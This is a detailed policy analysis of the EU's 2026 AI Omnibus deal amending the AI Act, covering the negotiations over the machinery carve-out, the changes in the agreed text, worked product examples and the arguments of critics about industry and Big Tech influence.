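Van Sparrentak added that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne". This is less convincing, because the rules for stand-alone systems would have started in August if the talks had failed for good. The technology associations were trying to prevent that, and had asked for a swift agreement in their April letter. But they also supported the full transfer, and some of their members could have benefited from it, because radio equipment includes phones and other wireless devices.

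### Eight days to a compromise

Germany then asked for less than Parliament did. On 30 April, at a meeting of ministers in Cyprus, the German state secretary Markus Richter recommended moving industrial rules to Section B and leaving the rest in Section A, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, replied that his country wanted "simplification, but not deregulation".

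Agence Europe lists Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents of Parliament's full transfer. Under the Council's usual voting rules, at least four countries that together have more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. These seven have a little over a fifth of the population, so they could not have blocked a concession to Germany without a large ally, which helps explain why the positions of France and Italy mattered.

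Negotiators also discussed alternatives to exempting whole sectors. One was to limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gave equal or better protection. Another was to classify fewer AI systems in products as high-risk. The other open questions, including the AI Office's powers and the wording of the nudifier ban, were easier. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides were "not that far apart" on them.

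On 5 May, the day before the talks resumed, the chief executives of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint article in newspapers including Germany's *Handelsblatt* and Italy's *Corriere della Sera*. *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (Sterling, 2026) reports that they had just met von der Leyen. They complained that Europe was still debating regulation while others were putting AI into robots and other physical systems. They wanted companies to be able to develop industrial AI without overlapping rules, and they asked for a stronger industrial policy and merger rules that would let European companies grow. All seven companies are European, and only Mistral mainly develops general-purpose models.

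Other groups pushed in the opposite direction. Germany's TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned that separate rules for each sector would create a patchwork, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*. IndustriAll Europe represents seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, including workers in many of the industries that wanted the exemption. In *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter sent to Virkkunen on 6 May, it defended the protections for workers.

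The member states' ambassadors met on the morning of 6 May to prepare a new position, and the trilogue started that evening. The negotiators reached a deal after nine hours, at about 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. It moved machinery to Section B and kept the other eleven product laws in Section A.

### Who moved the machinery clause

Caroli writes that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, and that industry's supporters used the days after the failed session to win over France and Italy. This lobbying softened the Council's position enough for a deal, although the Council still accepted only one of the twelve sectors. She considers the result "reasonably balanced", but says the left's gamble nearly failed under pressure from Merz's party and industry.

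The Greens give a similar account in Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), but one more favourable to themselves. They say that Merz's attempt to exempt German industry caused the delay, that negotiators blocked its further demands and that the Greens secured the nudifier ban. The ban did survive, but both mandates had contained one, so the Greens cannot take sole credit for it. They also say the Commission was unhappy with the new deadlines for its follow-up work, and the Commission did tell the Council in June that it was "deeply concerned" about having to finish guidelines and decisions on overlapping rules by August 2027.

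On 20 May, Merz confirmed to ZVEI, one of the associations behind the March letter, that his government had pushed to take machines largely out of the AI Act. He also thanked the association's president for raising the subject (Merz (2026), *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)*). Merz had an interest in claiming a success before an industry audience, but his claim matches the timing. The Council rejected any concession in April, Germany asked for an industrial exemption on 30 April, and a week later the Council accepted one for machinery.

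During the talks, the German machinery association VDMA said the Act was causing uncertainty and slowing the use of AI in factories. It called the AI Omnibus the "last chance" to prevent double regulation, according to plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. This is a commercial argument from the companies the clause directly affects, and it does not depend on what Big Tech wanted.

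German industry did not get everything it wanted. DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the machinery change a breakthrough but complained that the deal had left out medical technology, so the request from Siemens Healthineers had failed. Medical devices could still move later, because the Commission had already proposed this in a separate reform of the medical device laws and told the Council in June that the deal did not affect that proposal.

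The opponents also got part of what they had asked for. According to Caroli, bridging standards still tie machinery to the AI Act, and the Commission has to write AI requirements for machines before August 2028. Both measures resemble what Spain, Denmark and Slovenia wanted, which was to cut duplication without lowering protection.

For the remaining eleven laws, the negotiators created a way to limit AI Act requirements that a product law already covers. European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), a working table dated 8 May, shows the Commission's proposal, the two mandates and the agreed text side by side. The recital explaining this mechanism appears only in the column for the agreed text, so it was added during the talks. The table does not identify the government or company that first suggested the mechanism. There is also no public record of what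 Merz told the French and Italian governments or what they may have received in return.

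## 7 May 2026: what the deal changed in the law

The deal kept the Act's four risk levels. It changed the starting dates of the high-risk rules, moved one industry under a different law, added a ban and gave the AI Office much stronger powers. The final wording is in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. The Commission's proposal is on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments share documents.

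| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules start on 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission decides that enough help is available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Product-embedded high-risk systems | Rules start on 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
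| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but 2 February 2027 for generators already on the market | The same, but 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| Registration of self-exempted systems | Required, with nine items of information | Not required | Required, with seven items |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, where strictly necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, where necessary | Providers and deployers of all systems and models, where strictly necessary |
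| AI literacy | Companies must take measures to ensure that staff know enough | The Commission and member states encourage training | Companies must take measures to support staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any level |
| "Safety component" | A part that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | No change | The same two tests, with a narrower definition of a safety function |
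| Small mid-caps | Same treatment as large firms | Simpler documents and lower maximum fines | The same, except for fines for breaking a ban |
| AI Office | Can supervise systems built on their provider's own model | Sole supervisor of most such systems and of AI in very large platforms; later rules define its powers | Sole supervisor, with more exceptions; the law itself defines its powers |
| AI-made sexual images | No specific ban | No change | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
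| Machinery | The high-risk rules apply directly | No change | Machinery law takes over, with new AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Other products in Section A | The high-risk rules apply directly | No change | They still apply directly, but the Commission can limit duties that a product law already covers |

### Dates and registration

The high-risk rules now start on a fixed date even if the standards are late again. According to a recital, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time, but if it doesn't, only another amending law could delay the rules further. Without one, companies could face the same problem in December 2027 that they faced in August 2026.

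The delay covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. It does not cover the transparency duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that these can also apply to high-risk systems. Since 2 August 2026, for example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants has had to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The deal also kept the Commission's wider exemption for designs already on the market by the new dates, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

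The negotiators removed two items from the original list of registration details, which appears in Statewatch's *Annex II*. A provider that considers its system exempt no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the member states where it offers the system. It must still identify itself and the system, describe the system's purpose, and state which of the conditions in Article 6(3) it relies on.

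A journalist could therefore learn from the database that a company sells software for sorting university applications and claims that it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not why the company thinks so. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but the public cannot. The database entry meets the data protection authorities' concern that authorities would not know which documents to request, but they had also wanted the public to be able to see the provider's reasons.

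William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) said abolishing the duty would significantly reduce the administrative burden. The Commission had expected abolition to save each company only €100 a year, and cutting two items from a short form must save even less.

### Sensitive data, training and smaller firms

The new rule on sensitive data covers as many companies as the Commission wanted, but under a stricter test. As before, providers of high-risk systems may use data on ethnicity or health where "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias. Everyone else may do so only if they meet the same test and also show that the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The recitals give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, where bias could stop some groups from getting a permit.

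A company must also record why other data, such as artificial or anonymised data, would not have been enough. The permission took effect with the amending law in July 2026, so providers of high-risk systems can test for bias well before their other duties start. It doesn't oblige companies outside the high-risk rules to look for bias.

Companies still have to train staff, but the duty is weaker. They must take account of what their employees already know and how they will use the AI, but the law now states that they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The largest part of the savings the Commission had forecast came from dropping this duty, so the final law will probably save companies considerably less than it forecast.

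The relief for small mid-caps covers firms with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in annual turnover, according to Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. Big Tech companies are far too large to qualify. Small mid-caps can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and their maximum fine for most breaches is now the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €140 million that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €4.2 million (3% of turnover) instead of €15 million. The Commission wanted the lower limit to apply to banned uses of AI as well, but the negotiators excluded them, so the same firm still risks a fine of up to €35 million for a banned use.

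The deal also lets all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies use a simplified quality management system. The original Act allowed this only for the very smallest companies.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the original definition, a component was a safety component if it had a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property.

Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that a product uses solely for convenience, efficiency, automation, user assistance or quality control does not qualify, as long as these uses are unrelated to safety. White & Case advises companies that this may justify treating some of their systems as no longer high-risk.

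The effect is probably smaller than it first appears, because the second test remains. Another new clause confirms that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose, so software that times a lift's doors still counts. Makers of systems that cannot hurt anyone, such as a program that spots scratches in paintwork, benefit most clearly, because they now have a firmer legal basis for staying outside the high-risk rules.

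A further clause concerns products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to safety, such as interference with radio signals. AI in these products is not high-risk under the product rules. This could help makers of phones and other wireless devices, including Apple, Google and European manufacturers. The Commission's proposal contained neither this clause nor the new definition.

### A stronger AI Office

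As the Commission had proposed, the AI Office became the sole supervisor of AI systems built on their provider's own model and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The final text adds systems built on a model developed by another company in the same corporate group.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when the provider built the underlying model. These include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities also supervise most deployers. For example, if a French employer uses a Microsoft assistant built on Microsoft's own model, the AI Office supervises Microsoft and the French authorities supervise the employer.

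The Commission had proposed to define the AI Office's powers later, in an implementing act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts itself. The final text sets out those powers in the law. The Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order it to explain how its system works. It can also order a company to correct a breach and fine it up to the Act's normal limits. If the company doesn't cooperate, the Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €14 million a day.

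The AI Office can also end a case by accepting binding commitments from the company, which may be easier for the company than a formal finding against it. The Office must publish these decisions as well as its fines.

The new law partly addresses the data protection authorities' concern that the AI Office might choose not to act. A national authority can ask the Office to examine a suspected breach, and the Office must answer within four months. If it declines, it must give reasons, but the national authority still cannot take over the case.

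Under the recitals, officials assessing AI inside a very large platform should start with the risk assessments and audits already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This could spare companies such as Meta and Google some duplicate work, but the AI Office can still investigate and fine them under the AI Act.

The law requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources" but does not set a number of staff, so the threat these powers pose to Big Tech will depend on later budgets.

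### The nudifier ban

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent or the child's identity. The wording draws on the Council's and Parliament's mandates.

A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for making this material. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the material without significant technical changes to the system, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Such measures could include removing sexual images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its output. The provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or that others report. A single image that gets past good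 safeguards does not make the system illegal.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. Someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer, so this part of the ban doesn't apply to a teenager who makes such pictures of a classmate at home, though criminal law may.

The recitals exclude cartoons, physically impossible bodies and medical images made with the patient's consent. They also allow developers to test whether their systems can produce child abuse material where national law gives them a defence. Without this exception, developers might have been afraid to check whether their safeguards worked.

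### A new duty on model suppliers

The negotiators also strengthened a clause that the Commission had left alone. A company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's AI needs information from the supplier to comply. The original Act required providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to cover this in written agreements. The new text extends these agreements to AI models and makes a breach punishable by the same fines as other breaches of the high-risk rules.

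Under a related clause, when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may change its system in this way.

These clauses take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems. They place a new burden on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose models other firms build into their software. This suggests that not every change in the deal favoured Big Tech.

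### How machinery left the Act's direct reach

The deal moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the original Act, only a few articles applied directly to Section B products, mainly those that determine whether their AI is high-risk and those that amend other laws. The new text adds rules on real-world testing to these, but still leaves out the articles on risk management, documentation and human oversight.

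The Commission must now write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it, and they take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. For machinery, the two institutions have two months to object and can extend that period by another two.

The Commission's new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules start to apply to other products.

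Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they comply. A robot maker may therefore follow much the same technical standard as before, but under a single law.

The move still weakens the rules in two ways. First, the AI Act's high-risk duties start automatically for lifts and toys in August 2028, but the equivalent duties for machines depend on the Commission finishing its work on time. If it is late, machine makers will have to follow only the safety rules already in machinery law. Second, the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must copy leaves out the duties of deployers, such as an employer's duty to inform workers. The Commission might add something similar, but the new law does not require it.

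### The separate rule for other products

Toys, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and the other products in Section A remain directly under the AI Act. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) correctly gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in lifts and toys. White & Case also lists machinery and aviation equipment under this date, but both are now in Section B, as the firm explains for machinery later in the same article.

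The eleven remaining product laws could still replace some of the AI Act's duties. The Commission can limit a duty if a product law provides equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. For example, if the medical device rules already required manufacturers to manage every risk that the AI Act's risk management article covers, the Commission could allow them to follow only the medical device rules on risk management. The AI Act's rules on data and human oversight would still apply.

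Nothing changes for these products until the Commission adopts delegated acts, which it must do by 2 August 2027. It has to specify which systems benefit, which duties it is limiting and under what conditions. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Unlike the full transfer that Parliament wanted, the deal keeps the AI Act as the default and requires the Commission to justify each exception.

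The negotiators also tried to make the two sets of rules easier to follow together. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on how companies can meet the AI Act's duties within the risk and quality systems they already have. It must also ask the European standards bodies for standards that cover both laws.

Independent bodies that already check products under these laws can temporarily assess the AI in those products if they meet conditions such as independence and expertise. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. This partly addresses Siemens Healthineers' complaint that nobody had yet designated such bodies. Manufacturers that can check their own products under a product law may still do so if they also follow standards that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

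### What did not change

The deal left the duties on providers of general-purpose models unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) stresses that the new law does not suspend or delay these duties or the bans that already applied. The Commission's power to fine model providers started in August 2026 as planned.

In one small procedural change, the Commission can no longer make a code of practice for model providers generally binding by approving it in an implementing act. Providers can still show that they comply by relying on a code that the Commission considers adequate.

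The deal did not change the list of stand-alone high-risk uses, so AI for recruitment, credit scoring or policing is still high-risk. The negotiators did not remove any of the main requirements for these systems, such as human oversight, or lower the maximum fines for large companies.

### Three examples

The effects of the deal vary widely between companies, as three typical products show.

| Product | Before the deal | After the deal |
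|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool sold by a US software company | Seller must manage risks, check data, document, assess and register the tool from 2 August 2026. Employers must oversee it and inform staff from the same date | The same duties, from 2 December 2027 |
| Factory robot with an AI safety camera | Maker must follow machinery law and, from 2 August 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules | Maker must follow machinery law only, with new AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
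| Image generator run by a large model developer | Model duties from 2 August 2025. Marking from 2 August 2026 | Model duties unchanged. Marking from 2 December 2026 for an existing generator. Safeguards against sexual images from the same date |

Suppose the hiring tool ranks CVs for a German retailer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the high-risk duties for such tools now start 16 months later than planned. Both the seller and the retailer get the extra time, whether the seller is based in California or Munich. The tool profiles applicants, so the seller cannot exempt it under Article 6(3). A simpler product that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for the exemption, but the seller would still have to register it.

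If the seller built the tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office will supervise the seller. If it bought access to someone else's model, a national authority will supervise it, and the model's developer will have to agree in writing to provide the help the seller needs. Data protection and discrimination law protect applicants in the meantime. The deal did not postpone the chapter containing the AI Act's right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect until December 2027.

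The factory robot's camera, which stops the arm when a person comes too close, is plainly a safety component, so the new definition makes no difference. Assuming that machinery law requires an outside body to check the system, the original Act would have applied its high-risk rules directly. The maker now deals with one law instead of two and has up to another year before any new AI requirements apply. The AI Act's fines no longer apply to the maker, because the article on fines is not among those that cover Section B products.

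The factory's owner also benefits because it no longer has the AI Act's duties as a deployer of the robot's safety system. But if the owner uses separate software to evaluate its workers' performance, that software is still a stand-alone high-risk system. The machinery carve-out does not cover it, even if the workers operate machines.

The image generator's developer gains much less. Under the dates in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), it had until 2 December to mark images from a version launched in April 2026, but a separate new product launched in September had to mark its images from the day of launch. In return for these four months, the developer has to comply with a new ban. If users can regularly make naked pictures of real people by typing ordinary requests, the developer must have adequate safeguards or take the generator off the EU market.

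A developer with a turnover of €100 billion risks a fine of up to €7 billion for breaking this ban and up to €3 billion for failing to mark its images. The AI Office would handle both cases because the developer built the generator on its own model.

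## May 2026: the case that Europe gave in

On 7 May, Reuters reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech", but it did not name the critics or explain what the large US companies had gained. The only specific change it linked to company pressure was the machinery carve-out, which followed calls from businesses such as the European manufacturers Siemens and ASML. Another version of the story said that negotiators had excluded machinery, "ceding to pressure from businesses".

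Techzine's *EU weakens AI rules and faces criticism for kowtowing to Big Tech*, which drew on Reuters, reported that critics saw the deal as a "clear concession to the power of large technology companies".

The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* (2026) quotes two fuller accounts. The Register, a technology news site, called the deal a "big win" for the tech firms and industry groups that had lobbied for softer rules, and a "notable rollback" after years in which Brussels had marketed itself as "the world's tech cop". Politico mentioned American pressure over the EU's tech laws as well as warnings from European industry and governments. Under the heading "Is this a win for Big Tech?", The Week lists seven companies, all European, whose bosses had just warned against over-regulation.

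Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, from the American business school, also describes pressure from several directions, including European industry groups and US technology firms.

### Whom the critics blamed

Several organisations criticised the deal under their own names. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) published *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) on the day of the deal. IndustriAll Europe and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) responded a day later, ETUC in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). The European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) followed on 11 May with *AI Omnibus* (2026). *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights* (Naranjo and Day, 2026) gave the view of Liberties, a civil liberties group. The longest critique is *The AI Omnibus* (2026),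 a joint analysis that the digital rights network EDRi published in June with eight partners, including Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL.

| Organisation | Main concern | Whom it blames, or who it says gains |
|---|---|---|
| BEUC | Consumers | Industry in general gains |
| EDRi and partners | Digital and human rights | Industry lobbyists, the German government and their allies in Parliament and the Council |
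| ECNL | Fundamental rights and public participation | Private companies, especially the AI industry, gain |
| Liberties | Civil liberties | Big Tech |
| industriAll Europe | Industrial workers | Industrial lobbying, the Commission, some governments and some groups in Parliament |
| ETUC | Workers in general | Nobody in May; parts of the machinery industry in August |

Of these six, only Liberties clearly named Big Tech. Naranjo and Day wrote that lawmakers seemed ready to weaken safeguards to "grease the wheels for Big Tech", but they meant the AI Omnibus and the Data Omnibus together. The gains for AI companies that they described in most detail, such as using people's private documents or chat history for AI without permission, come from the Data Omnibus. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026), published in April, warned that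 changes to the GDPR, which are also part of the Data Omnibus, could let Big Tech collect more personal data to train AI.

An economic version of the charge doesn't depend on who lobbied for what. Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, made it in *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the November 2025 package. She argued that looser rules would mostly help large US providers, whatever the official aim, because EU firms attract far less AI investment than their US competitors. This is plausible for rules that apply to every seller of AI software. It fits the machinery carve-out, which was not yet part of the package, less well because the companies that benefit directly are machine makers.

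BEUC complained that the deal extended "regulatory privileges to larger companies", referring to small mid-caps, not Big Tech. EDRi notes that the EU may soon raise the limits for this group to 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover, and argues that a firm of that size can still sell surveillance tools that harm people. That is a fair objection to judging risk by company size, but even the higher limits would exclude every Big Tech company.

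Most of the critics also attacked the delay, which the institutions defended by pointing out that the standards were late. The critics made five other main arguments.

### Less public information about exempt systems

Companies that use the Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems, but they no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming it or the countries where they offer the systems. EDRi regards the exemption itself as a victory for industry lobbyists in the original negotiations, because it lets a company decide that its own product is not high-risk. ECNL says negotiators added the public register in 2024 to limit abuse of that freedom, and argues that meaningful scrutiny "becomes difficult" without the deleted information.

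Suppose a campaign group in Spain is worried about software that helps process benefit claims. It can find the product in the database and see which condition the company relies on, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone offers the product in Spain. The group would have to ask public bodies or the company.

Lawmakers answer in a recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that the exempt systems pose no significant risk, so a shorter entry is more proportionate, and that authorities can still ask for the full assessment. This reasoning is partly circular, because outsiders want to see the company's reasons in case it was wrong to conclude that its system poses no significant risk.

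The critics are right that the public has lost something useful. But the loss is weak evidence that the EU surrendered to Big Tech, because the technology associations had asked that these systems not be registered at all.

EDRi also criticises a change affecting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They must now request a company's AI Act documents from the authority that supervises the market, instead of using a direct right of access under the Act. EDRi expects this to slow their investigations, especially of systems used by the police or migration authorities. The new law requires the supervising authority to respond "without undue delay" and preserves any right to request information directly under other laws, so the change matters most for bodies that have no such right.

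### Risks to workers that machinery law does not cover

The trade unions objected mainly to the machinery carve-out. EDRi also objects to it, arguing that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a machine can also set the pace of work, allocate tasks, monitor employees or treat some of them unfairly.

The carve-out does not affect some of the systems behind this concern, because software that evaluates workers or allocates tasks according to their behaviour is still a stand-alone high-risk system. The difficult case is a single system used for both safety and monitoring, such as a camera that stops a robot when someone comes too close and also records how fast each person works. A recital explains which assessment procedure applies when AI in a Section A product also has a use on the stand-alone list. But machinery is now in Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply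 to AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the carve-out covers the whole system.

Much of what EDRi fears losing should return when the Commission writes AI requirements into machinery law. But the amending law calls these additions "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as equal treatment. The Commission must take the Act's objectives into account, but the narrower wording gives it room to leave out risks such as discrimination, so EDRi's argument is stronger here than on monitoring.

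In August, two ETUC officials illustrated the safety risk in *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* (Social Europe, 2026). In their example, a forklift uses AI to detect people and brake in an emergency. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise him, and the driver only just stops in time. Because there is no record, nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself caused the failure. The officials say that machinery law currently has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act, and that the carve-out leaves a gap in workers' protection until August 2028.

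The delay causes most of this gap. The forklift would have had to wait just as long if machinery had stayed in Section A. The carve-out adds only the risk that the rules will be late or incomplete. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as moving the main technical requirements into machinery law rather than abolishing them.

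ETUC also feared that a narrower definition of "safety component" would let dangerous systems escape the high-risk rules. In August, its officials cited the forklift's brake as a system at risk from further narrowing. Under the definition lawmakers adopted, the brake clearly remains a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure could cause them. EDRi makes a more careful argument. It accepts that the test based on the consequences of failure is an important safeguard, but expects companies to describe borderline systems as tools for efficiency or convenience. A provider does determine its system's intended purpose, so authorities will have to check whether a failure could hurt someone.

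The unions have a good argument against the stated reason for the carve-out. ETUC said the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and the new law supports this. One recital states that the Act's requirements complement product laws "without duplicating them" and that companies can include AI risks in the risk and quality systems they already have. Another justifies the carve-out because applying the AI Act and machinery law together "might lead to overlaps". Before the deal, industriAll Europe had asked for evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers, a study of the effects on worker safety, and a binding guarantee that the move would not reduce protection. The final text comes close to that guarantee by requiring protection "consistent" with the AI Act.

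According to industriAll Europe, manufacturers won a similar dispute in 2023, during the negotiations on the Machinery Regulation. Lawmakers cut the number of machinery categories that need an outside check from 25 to six and removed the term "high-risk machinery". AI in a product is high-risk under the AI Act only if the product needs such a check, so this change also limited how many machines the Act's high-risk rules would cover. This supports the union's claim that industry has influenced machinery rules for years, but the influence came from manufacturers rather than Big Tech.

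### More use of sensitive data

BEUC said the deal allowed "uncontrolled processing of previously protected personal data". That overstates the new clause, which lets companies use the data only to find and correct bias and requires them to delete it afterwards. BEUC also called for stronger safeguards on using such data to train AI, but the Data Omnibus deals with training more generally.

ECNL argued that there are many other ways to reduce discrimination, and that the original Act already allowed the use of sensitive data where it mattered most, in high-risk systems. The clause partly addresses the first point by requiring companies to try other data first. Against the second, the recitals state that bias can also come from the organisations that use a system or from systems that are not high-risk. For instance, a city council could not easily test a permit-scoring tool for ethnic bias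 without knowing the applicants' ethnicity.

One of the safeguards is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes. EDRi objects to relying on it, citing research showing that advanced AI tools can still work out who the people are. This weakens that safeguard but not the limits on access or the duty to delete the data.

EDRi also points to a gap in supervision, which is probably the critics' best point on sensitive data. Most of the Act's duties don't apply to systems outside the high-risk group, so authorities will find it harder to notice when a company misuses sensitive data. Data protection authorities can ask for the company's written justification, but they need a reason to ask, and there is no public list of companies relying on the new permission.

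This part of the deal also has the clearest link to Big Tech, because the permission is as broad as Google requested, although the negotiators kept the stricter test of necessity.

ECNL sees a larger threat in how the Data Omnibus could affect the AI Act. A system that profiles people can never use the Article 6(3) exemption, and the Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as a certain use of personal data. If the Data Omnibus narrowed the meaning of personal data, the developer of a recruitment tool could claim that it was unable to identify the people in its data, so the data were not personal and the tool did not profile anyone. The developer might then be able to claim the exemption. This would weaken the AI Act without amending its text, but it depends on the Data Omnibus, which negotiators had not agreed in May 2026.

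### Reopening a law before it applies

The digital rights groups cared at least as much about the deal's effect on future laws as about its content. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), its shorter call for lawmakers to reject the agreement, warned that powerful companies could now treat "implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". The joint analysis describes a pattern in which companies call safeguards a burden, ask for "targeted" simplification, then push for delays, exceptions and weaker oversight. It adds that any political majority could use the same shortcut, so even people who like this deal should worry about the method.

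The EU did reopen the high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone, and it had plans for more changes. The Commission had announced a "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the combined effect of its digital laws. Lewis Silkin wrote in November 2025 that this review would look for further adjustments to propose in the second half of the Commission's term. However, the Commission announced the review six months before the May deal, and both came from its simplification programme, so the review is not evidence that the deal encouraged companies to ask for more.

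Lewis Silkin also disputed the idea that a "Washington effect", a turn towards American-style deregulation, was replacing the EU's habit of setting rules that other countries copy. The firm, which was judging only the Commission's proposal, considered "calibration, not capitulation" the more convincing description of the AI changes. By contrast, EDRi called the EU a "champion in a race to the bottom". That description is hard to reconcile with Reuters' observation that the rules were still considered the strictest in the world after the changes.

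The deal left the duties on general-purpose models in force despite Meta's complaints, which is further evidence against the broad version of EDRi's argument. Companies got changes where the rules had not started, the standards were late, and governments such as Germany's supported the changes. A precedent that requires all these conditions is less dangerous than one that any large company can use at will.

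The Commission can now limit some of the AI Act's duties for products such as toys and medical devices through delegated acts, without proposing a new law. BEUC criticised this power. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026), a report for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, describes BEUC's criticism as a warning about a back door for later deregulation.

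The comparison is only partly fair, because the power covers only duties that already have a match in a product law. The amending law also lets Parliament or the Council block each act, or withdraw the power at any time. But they have to notice a problem and gather a majority to act, and the power renews automatically every five years unless one of them objects. BEUC is therefore right that the decisions on individual products will attract much less attention than the trilogues did.

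### A rushed process without a full impact assessment

Before the trilogues ended, critics had attacked how the EU was making the law. On 15 April, EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), signed by 41 organisations and experts, called the AI Omnibus "procedurally deeply flawed" and said it went far beyond technical changes. Naranjo and Day wrote in May that if the law was adopted in June, it would be one of the fastest digital laws to pass in the past decade.

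ECNL describes what was missing in the most detail. It says the Commission invited mainly companies to its "reality check" meetings and published neither a proper justification of the effects on fundamental rights nor clear evidence that the changes were necessary. The Commission also did not consult the Advisory Forum, a body the AI Act provides for, because nobody had set it up yet.

The law firm CMS described the preparation more favourably, writing in *Digital omnibus on AI* that the proposal followed "months of consultation with industry, SMEs, civil society and Member States". The Commission did consult the public through an open call for evidence, though that is not the same as inviting people to a meeting, and it produced some analysis in the staff working document that accompanied its proposal.

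The official reason for the speed was the approaching deadline. Parliament's press release said both institutions intended to adopt the deal before 2 August 2026, when the rules for stand-alone systems were due to start. This is a good reason to pass the delay quickly, but it does not explain why lawmakers had to settle everything else at the same time. The rules for AI in machinery were not due until August 2027, so the EU could have delayed the high-risk rules first and taken another year over the carve-out. Industry associations had themselves suggested a separate law for the delay.

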